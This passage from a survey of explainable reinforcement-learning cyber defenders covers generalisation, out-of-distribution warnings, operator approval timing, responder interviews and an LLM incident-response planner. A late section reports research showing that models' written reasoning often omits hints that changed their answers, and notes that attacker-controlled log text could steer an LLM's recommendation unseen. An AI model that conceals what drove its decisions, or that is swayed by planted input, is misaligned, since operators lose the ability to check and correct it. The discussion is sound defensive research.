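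All these tests infer the agent's reasons from its behaviour. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) object that checking an explanation against an unreadable network is not the same as checking it against a known mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 game console in software so that researchers can trace every pixel to its true cause and apply gradient methods. They have not yet used it to rank explanation methods.

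No method passes every test, and none of these benchmarks includes a network defender.

### New attackers and new networks

*Beyond CAGE* tested six defenders that a team at Apple had entered in CAGE Challenge 2. When the team swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, the defenders' losses rose by 89% to 213%. Each bit of the observation refers to a particular machine, and decoys that suit one operating system don't work on another, so the defenders had learned facts about these servers that were no longer true. Giving the attacker extra routes through the network, without changing the machines, did much less harm.

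The team also tested the defenders against an attacker they had never seen. It worked like Meander, except that it could attack machines it had already compromised, which wasted some of its turns. Simple baseline defenders did better against it than against Meander, but five of the six trained defenders did worse, with losses 11% to 65% higher. A defender that has learned how a stronger attacker behaves can have more trouble stopping a weaker one that behaves differently.

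Later researchers have tried to make defenders less dependent on particular machines. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, represent the network as a graph of connected machines and apply the same calculation to each machine. Their defenders coped without retraining when up to six machines were removed from the network. Defenders that used the standard observation did better, but only when trained separately on each network.

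*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) applies a related design to CAGE Challenge 4, also to avoid retraining. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) claims success on unseen networks and against attackers with new behaviour. KEEP's performance collapsed against an attacker with new techniques, which is a reason to test such claims on many kinds of attacker.

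Graphs may also help explanations generalise. A reason such as "the attacker controls a machine next to the operational server" can apply to a new network, unlike "bit 37 changed". In one version of Nyberg and Johnson's defender, the score for each machine depends only on machines within a fixed number of links of it, so an explanation of that score can ignore the rest of the network.

A surrogate fitted to familiar episodes has no examples of how the policy responds to a new attack, so it may stop matching the policy just when an operator needs the explanation. The reported agreement can also fall without the surrogate getting any worse. Suppose a new attack makes the gateway network block at one step in ten instead of one in a hundred. If the surrogate from the first example stayed as accurate as before on both blocking and non-blocking steps, its overall agreement would still drop from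 99% to 92%, because the original figure partly reflected how rarely the network blocked in the recordings.

Nyberg and Johnson kept the B-line attacker out of training and used it only for testing. Researchers could test surrogates the same way, by fitting them to episodes with one attacker and measuring agreement on interventions against another. They would have to repeat the test after retraining the defender. Potteiger and colleagues found that defenders adapted to new attackers remained effective against the original ones, but a similar score doesn't mean the policy still acts for the same reasons.

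### Warning that a situation is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution warning alerts the operator when the current situation is unlike the training data. Samaddar and colleagues built one for the behaviour-tree defender in CAGE Challenge 2. For each standard attacker, they recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and listed every transition, meaning an observation, the defender's action and the next observation. A new transition counts as unfamiliar if its probability in these recordings is at or below a chosen threshold.

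They tested the check on 1,000 new episodes against each attacker it already knew:

| Probability threshold | Episodes flagged, Meander | Episodes flagged, B-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 or 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An episode is flagged if even one of its 100 transitions is unfamiliar, so raising the threshold slightly flags almost every episode. Samaddar and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so the defender raises a warning when it sees a transition that never occurred in the recordings.

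They then let the attacker switch from Meander to B-line at a random step. The check raised a warning at the next step, and the defender restored the affected machine, then changed strategy one step later. Without the restore, the warnings continued even after the defender changed strategy. The paper illustrates the one-step delay with five episodes. Over 1,000 episodes with the restore, the check raised zero to two warnings per episode, so some switches apparently raised none.

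To simulate an unknown attacker, Samaddar and colleagues removed everything the defender had learned about B-line. The check still detected the switch promptly, and it raised many more warnings per episode because its recordings no longer included the observations and transitions that B-line causes. But B-line is a conspicuous attacker that heads straight for the operational server. A quieter attacker that produced only familiar observations would trigger no warning. The check might also raise many warnings about harmless new software.

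The warning can explain why the defender acted when it did. If the warning triggers a restore, an accurate explanation is, "The defender restored this server because the latest change had never appeared in a million recorded steps." This explanation is faithful because the warning rule caused the action. It could also show the most similar recorded transition so that the operator can see what was new.

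Even if the warning doesn't trigger the action, the operator can use it to judge how far to rely on the rest of the explanation. A belief of 0.81 is much less reliable if it is based on readings unlike any in training. A surrogate's reason should carry the same warning, since the surrogate's agreement with the policy was measured on familiar episodes. Samaddar and colleagues intend such cases to go to human experts, although their experiments used an automatic restore.

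### When the attacker shapes the evidence

*Beyond CAGE* points out that the defending agent can itself be a target. An attacker who can influence the alerts can also influence the belief calculated from them. Fewer alerts keep the belief low and delay the response, while misleading ones can provoke a block that interrupts service. The explanation repeats the distortion. It may correctly report that the defender acted because of a failed login, although the attacker staged that login to get a reaction.

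The tests in this section can't detect false evidence such as a staged login. Removing the login would change the agent's action, as the explanation predicts, so the explanation would pass. An out-of-distribution check helps only if the false evidence looks unusual.

Defenders can reduce the risk by using several sources that one intruder is unlikely to control, and by storing logs where a compromised machine can't alter them. They can require stronger or independent evidence before taking the most disruptive measures, though this causes some delay. Randomised thresholds, as in Hammar and Stadler's game, make the response harder to predict.

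An explanation can also show how much a decision depends on each source. In the worked example, the defender blocked when its belief was 0.81. Without the second reading, its belief would have been 0.18. If that reading came entirely from one machine that the intruder might control, the operator would know to verify it first.

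## Do explanations help the people who must approve or override a response?

An explanation can be true but come too late to be useful. The operator on duty has seconds or minutes to approve or reverse a defender's response. An investigator can spend days examining the same decision after the attack. A developer can study the defender for weeks and change it before anyone installs it.

So far, the best evidence that explanations are useful comes from developers. Engineers used attribution scores to find the software bug behind the late skill in the fighting game, and Yu and colleagues used AIRS to find two bugs in CyberBattleSim's reward. In both cases, people acted on an explanation and could check independently that it was right. How useful an explanation is to an operator depends largely on how quickly the intruder moves.

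### How much time an intruder leaves

After breaking into one machine, an intruder usually tries to reach others, which security companies call lateral movement. In 2025 this took 29 minutes on average and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to Security Today's summary of CrowdStrike's annual threat report, *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four among customers of ReliaQuest, another security company. Both companies sell defensive products and have a reason to stress speed, but their averages are close. Neither average shows how many intrusions spread within the first five minutes.

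FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), a US advisory updated in November 2025, reports that the Akira ransomware group sometimes stole data just over two hours after entry. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) reports that Sophos analysed 661 incidents and found that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and permissions on many company networks.

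Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports a much shorter time, but the 22 seconds is the median time between a break-in and the transfer of access to a second criminal group, not a measure of spread. Such transfers happened in 9% of Mandiant's investigations. In one case, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection.

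These times may already be out of date. In its October 2026 report, Microsoft warns that AI has cut the time needed for lateral movement and data theft from days to minutes. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, describes this warning but gives no measured average. Sophos had seen no dramatic change from generative AI in cases up to October 2025.

An operator who needs ten minutes could therefore stop a typical intrusion before it spreads, if the defender notices it immediately and someone is on duty. Both conditions often fail. In the Sophos cases, the median time from the start of malicious activity to detection was three days, and 88% of ransomware encryption happened outside business hours. The fastest intrusion in CrowdStrike's data spread in less than 30 seconds, the length of one step for the gateway defender, so no one could have read an explanation in time.

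### Approving first or reversing afterwards

The worked example shows how much a delay for approval can lose. Suppose the gateway defender reaches its belief of 0.81 and asks an operator for permission to block, and suppose the operator always makes the right decision. If an intruder is inside, every step of review loses 9 points, or about 7.3 points on average at this belief. In the other 19% of cases, the operator prevents a false alarm and the open gateway is worth about 72 points, which adds 13.7 points on average. This gives

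expected reward with approval = 10.1 + 13.7 − 7.3 × steps of review

Blocking without approval earns 10.1 points, so waiting for even a perfect operator is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about 56 seconds. An answer after 30 seconds gives an expected reward of 16.5 points, and an answer after ten minutes gives about −120.

These numbers depend on the designers' rewards, which count an intruder's damage as equal at every step. If an intruder does little harm before reaching a second machine, the operator has more time, and the averages of around half an hour are a better guide to how much.

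If the operator can reopen the gateway, the defender can block at once while the operator reviews the decision. A slow review then matters only when there is no intruder, in which case each step of delay loses one point of service. The average loss is 0.19 points per step, about 38 times less than when the defender waits for permission. In this case, the operator needs the explanation to include any evidence that the alarm was false and that reopening the gateway would be safe.

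Organisations can mix the two arrangements. The gateway defender could revoke certificates by itself, since that interrupts service for only one step, but need approval to block all customers. Britain's defence research programme on autonomous cyber defence has built a similar prototype. It analyses alerts and either triggers or recommends containment measures that a non-expert can understand, which gives specialists time for the full recovery. The prototype's developers consider records of a defender's reasoning essential for trust, and expect people will have to stay involved in safety-critical military uses.

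### What people learn from explanations

Trust is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but an operator can trust a defender more without getting better at spotting its mistakes. At a belief of 0.81, about 19 of every 100 proposed blocks are false alarms. An operator who approves all 100 is right about 81 times and catches none of the false alarms. An explanation that only persuades people to approve would produce the same result, along with high scores for trust and satisfaction.

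Controlled studies of reinforcement-learning agents have mostly used games. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues showed 124 non-experts an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, bars that split the expected reward into its parts, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher on understanding the agent than the group that saw neither. For the gateway, this would mean showing the operator both which alerts mattered and the expected service and losses, although the extra material takes longer to read.

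In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2020), 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II and read explanations based on a model of which game events cause which others. They then predicted what the agents would do and separately rated their satisfaction and trust. The paper reports that the causal explanations did better than two alternatives on these measures. The predictions are the most relevant result for an operator because they test whether people learned something true about the agent.

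An investigator must instead choose what to look at in a long recording. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber et al., 2021) showed people short summaries of agents playing Pac-Man. Participants understood the agents significantly better when the summaries contained important moments rather than random ones. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases. But if importance means the difference in value between actions, a summary of the gateway defender could leave out the block, just as a ranking of critical steps would put it last.

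*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024) showed people the outcome of an agent's chosen action next to the outcome of an alternative. The study compared this display with reward decomposition and tested whether people could work out what the agents preferred. Participants did significantly better with the two combined. An operator deciding when to respond could use a similar display to compare blocking now with blocking a minute later, but the study did not test this.

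Neither these four studies nor the tests of *DeepXplain* and C-MADF had security staff approve responses against a deadline. A useful experiment would give analysts both justified and mistaken responses, with and without explanations, and record how many of each they approved and how long they took. It would also need a group that saw only the defender's belief, because that single number might help as much as a full explanation.

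### What incident responders weigh

Interviews can at least show which reasons experienced people consider. *Cyber incident response decision making* (Groenendaal, Barjas and Helsloot, 2021) reports interviews with six consultants about difficult incidents they had handled. Four had more than ten years' experience, and the other two had between five and ten. The interviewers asked what the consultants had noticed, which options they had considered, and whether they would have decided differently if a key feature of the situation had changed.

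All six usually preferred to wait and investigate before removing an intruder. One described the right moment as the "striking zone", between acting too early and acting too late. Acting too early shows the intruder that someone is watching, and the intruder may then hide, change methods or start damaging systems. Responders may also miss another way in, which lets the intruder return unseen. If they wait too long, the intruder may steal more data, or go quiet so that they lose track of the intruder.

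The gateway defender also waits for evidence, but only to learn whether there is an intruder. The consultants keep waiting after they know there is one, so that they can find every machine the intruder controls. The gateway reward has no term for finding these machines, since the final measure always ends the intrusion. A consultant who asked the defender "why now?" would want to know whether it had found all the ways in, and an explanation that gave only the belief and the threshold would leave that out.

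The same concern weakens the case for blocking first and reviewing later, because the intruder will still know that the defender reacted even after an operator reopens a gateway.

The consultants named several signs that would make them act without full certainty:

- The intruder seems about to launch ransomware.
- The intruder can reach the organisation's most critical secrets.
- Large amounts of data are leaving the network.
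- Someone has copied the contents of Active Directory.
- The intruder changes tactics or starts to disappear from view.
- The responders have caught the intrusion at an early stage.

An operator could check most of these quickly, so they would make good headings for an explanation of urgency. The last matters most for a fast automated defender, because it suggests that the usual advice to wait applies less when the intruder has just arrived.

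Waiting sometimes went badly. One consultant advised a telecommunications company in Asia to leave intruders in place while the team looked for more traces, although the company wanted to remove them. Overnight the intruders downloaded 500 gigabytes of data. The consultant said that in hindsight it would have been better to remove the intruders' access tool, but that this would also have shown them what the team could see. As with the chemical-plant replays, it is hard to judge the decision to wait by its outcome.

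Most of the consultants described the decision to stop waiting as intuitive. Groenendaal and colleagues relate this to research on firefighters and other experts, who tend to recognise a familiar situation and choose the first response that seems workable. Experts who decide this way can overlook signs that don't fit the situation they think they recognise. Listing only the evidence for an intrusion could make this problem worse, so explanations should also show the strongest evidence against one. At least two consultants recommended giving someone the job of arguing against the team's view.

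Six interviews can't establish how responders in general behave, and the participants chose which incidents to describe. They were also outside specialists who often arrive after ransomware has finished encrypting the network. Staff who watch alerts as they come in may have different priorities.

### A planner that writes out its reasoning

Language models seem well suited to this work because they can turn logs and numbers into ordinary sentences. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, which Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes a system that reads incident logs and recommends a series of responses. The system uses a 14-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1, small enough to run on widely available hardware.

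The researchers first trained the model on 68,000 examples of incidents, each with a correct answer and written reasoning that explains it. Only 500 examples came from attacks on their own test network. Two larger language models generated the rest. During an incident, the system works as follows:

1. Look up current information about the software flaws and addresses that appear in the logs.
2. Have the language model propose three possible actions.
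3. For each action, have the same model simulate the rest of the recovery three times.
4. Choose the action with the shortest average predicted recovery, and repeat until the model predicts that recovery is complete.

The model tracks progress through six stages: containing the attack, assessing it, preserving evidence, removing the intruder, preventing a repeat and restoring services. One test case is a ransomware infection. The researchers compared the system's answers with the correct plan, which begins by disconnecting the infected server. This fits the consultants' exception for ransomware. The next steps are to check the network for other infected machines and to copy the server's disk before wiping it.

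Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 recorded incidents from four public collections and on five false alarms. Its average recovery time was 13.46, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. About 3% of its recoveries failed, a similar share to Gemini's. When the system did not compare possible actions, its average recovery time rose to about 21.

Each action adds one unit to these times, or two if it includes unnecessary steps, regardless of how long it takes. Copying a disk, which can take two hours by the paper's estimate, therefore counts the same as a one-minute command. Timing starts when the response begins, so it leaves out the time the system spends choosing. The paper's chart of planning times has a scale in hundreds of seconds per step, which would be too slow for the gateway defender.

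The researchers also compared their planner with PPO on CAGE Challenge 2, without its decoys, and on a second intrusion simulation. The two methods had similar recovery times and failure rates, but the planner took fewer ineffective actions on CAGE Challenge 2. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each type of incident, while the planner needed none but did more computation for each decision. A PPO defender could therefore respond faster to an attack it had trained for, while the planner could be more useful against an unfamiliar one.

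Hammar and colleagues expect operators to check the plans, but leave tests in a working security centre to future research. They cite an interview study of how analysts use language models during incidents, but interviews alone can't show whether the written reasoning helps an analyst reject a bad plan.

### Is the written reasoning why the system acted?

In this planner, the reasoning can explain at most why the model proposed an action. The system chose that action because it had the shortest predicted recovery time of the three candidates. A faithful explanation would therefore show all three with their predicted times, for example 3, 4 and 4 units. If the operator sees only a paragraph supporting the chosen action, they can't tell whether the choice was close. The predictions may also be wrong, since they come from the same model that proposed the actions.

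The reasoning does have some effect on the proposals. In a test on 500 incidents, the trained model matched the correct action 89% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first and 81% when it didn't. This shows that writing out the reasoning helps on average, but not that any particular sentence describes what produced an action.

However, a model's written reasoning can omit something that changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the full-size DeepSeek-R1. A security log can contain similar hints, because attackers control some of its text, such as file names and web requests. That text could influence a recommendation without appearing in the reasons the operator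 reads.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a different test in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* and found far fewer problems. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and looked for contradictory answers that were each supported by a plausible argument. DeepSeek-R1 did this in 0.37% of pairs. The two results are compatible because the first study planted a misleading influence, as an attacker would try to do, while this one looked for inconsistency in answers to ordinary questions.

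A language model that explains a separate reinforcement-learning agent has a further handicap, because it did not make the decision. Kim and colleagues' tests in Crafter showed that such explanations can be fluent but unreliable. For the gateway defender, software could avoid the problem by inserting the policy's own numbers into a fixed sentence that an operator can read in a few seconds: "Belief in an intrusion rose from 0.17 to 0.81 after a second suspicious reading, and the threshold is 0.75."

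The planner from the 2026 conference could not produce a comparable reason for waiting. Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action as one that brings the recovery no closer. By that definition, waiting for another alert is a hallucination unless it helps to assess the attack, even when waiting is the right decision, as it is on the gateway after the first suspicious reading.
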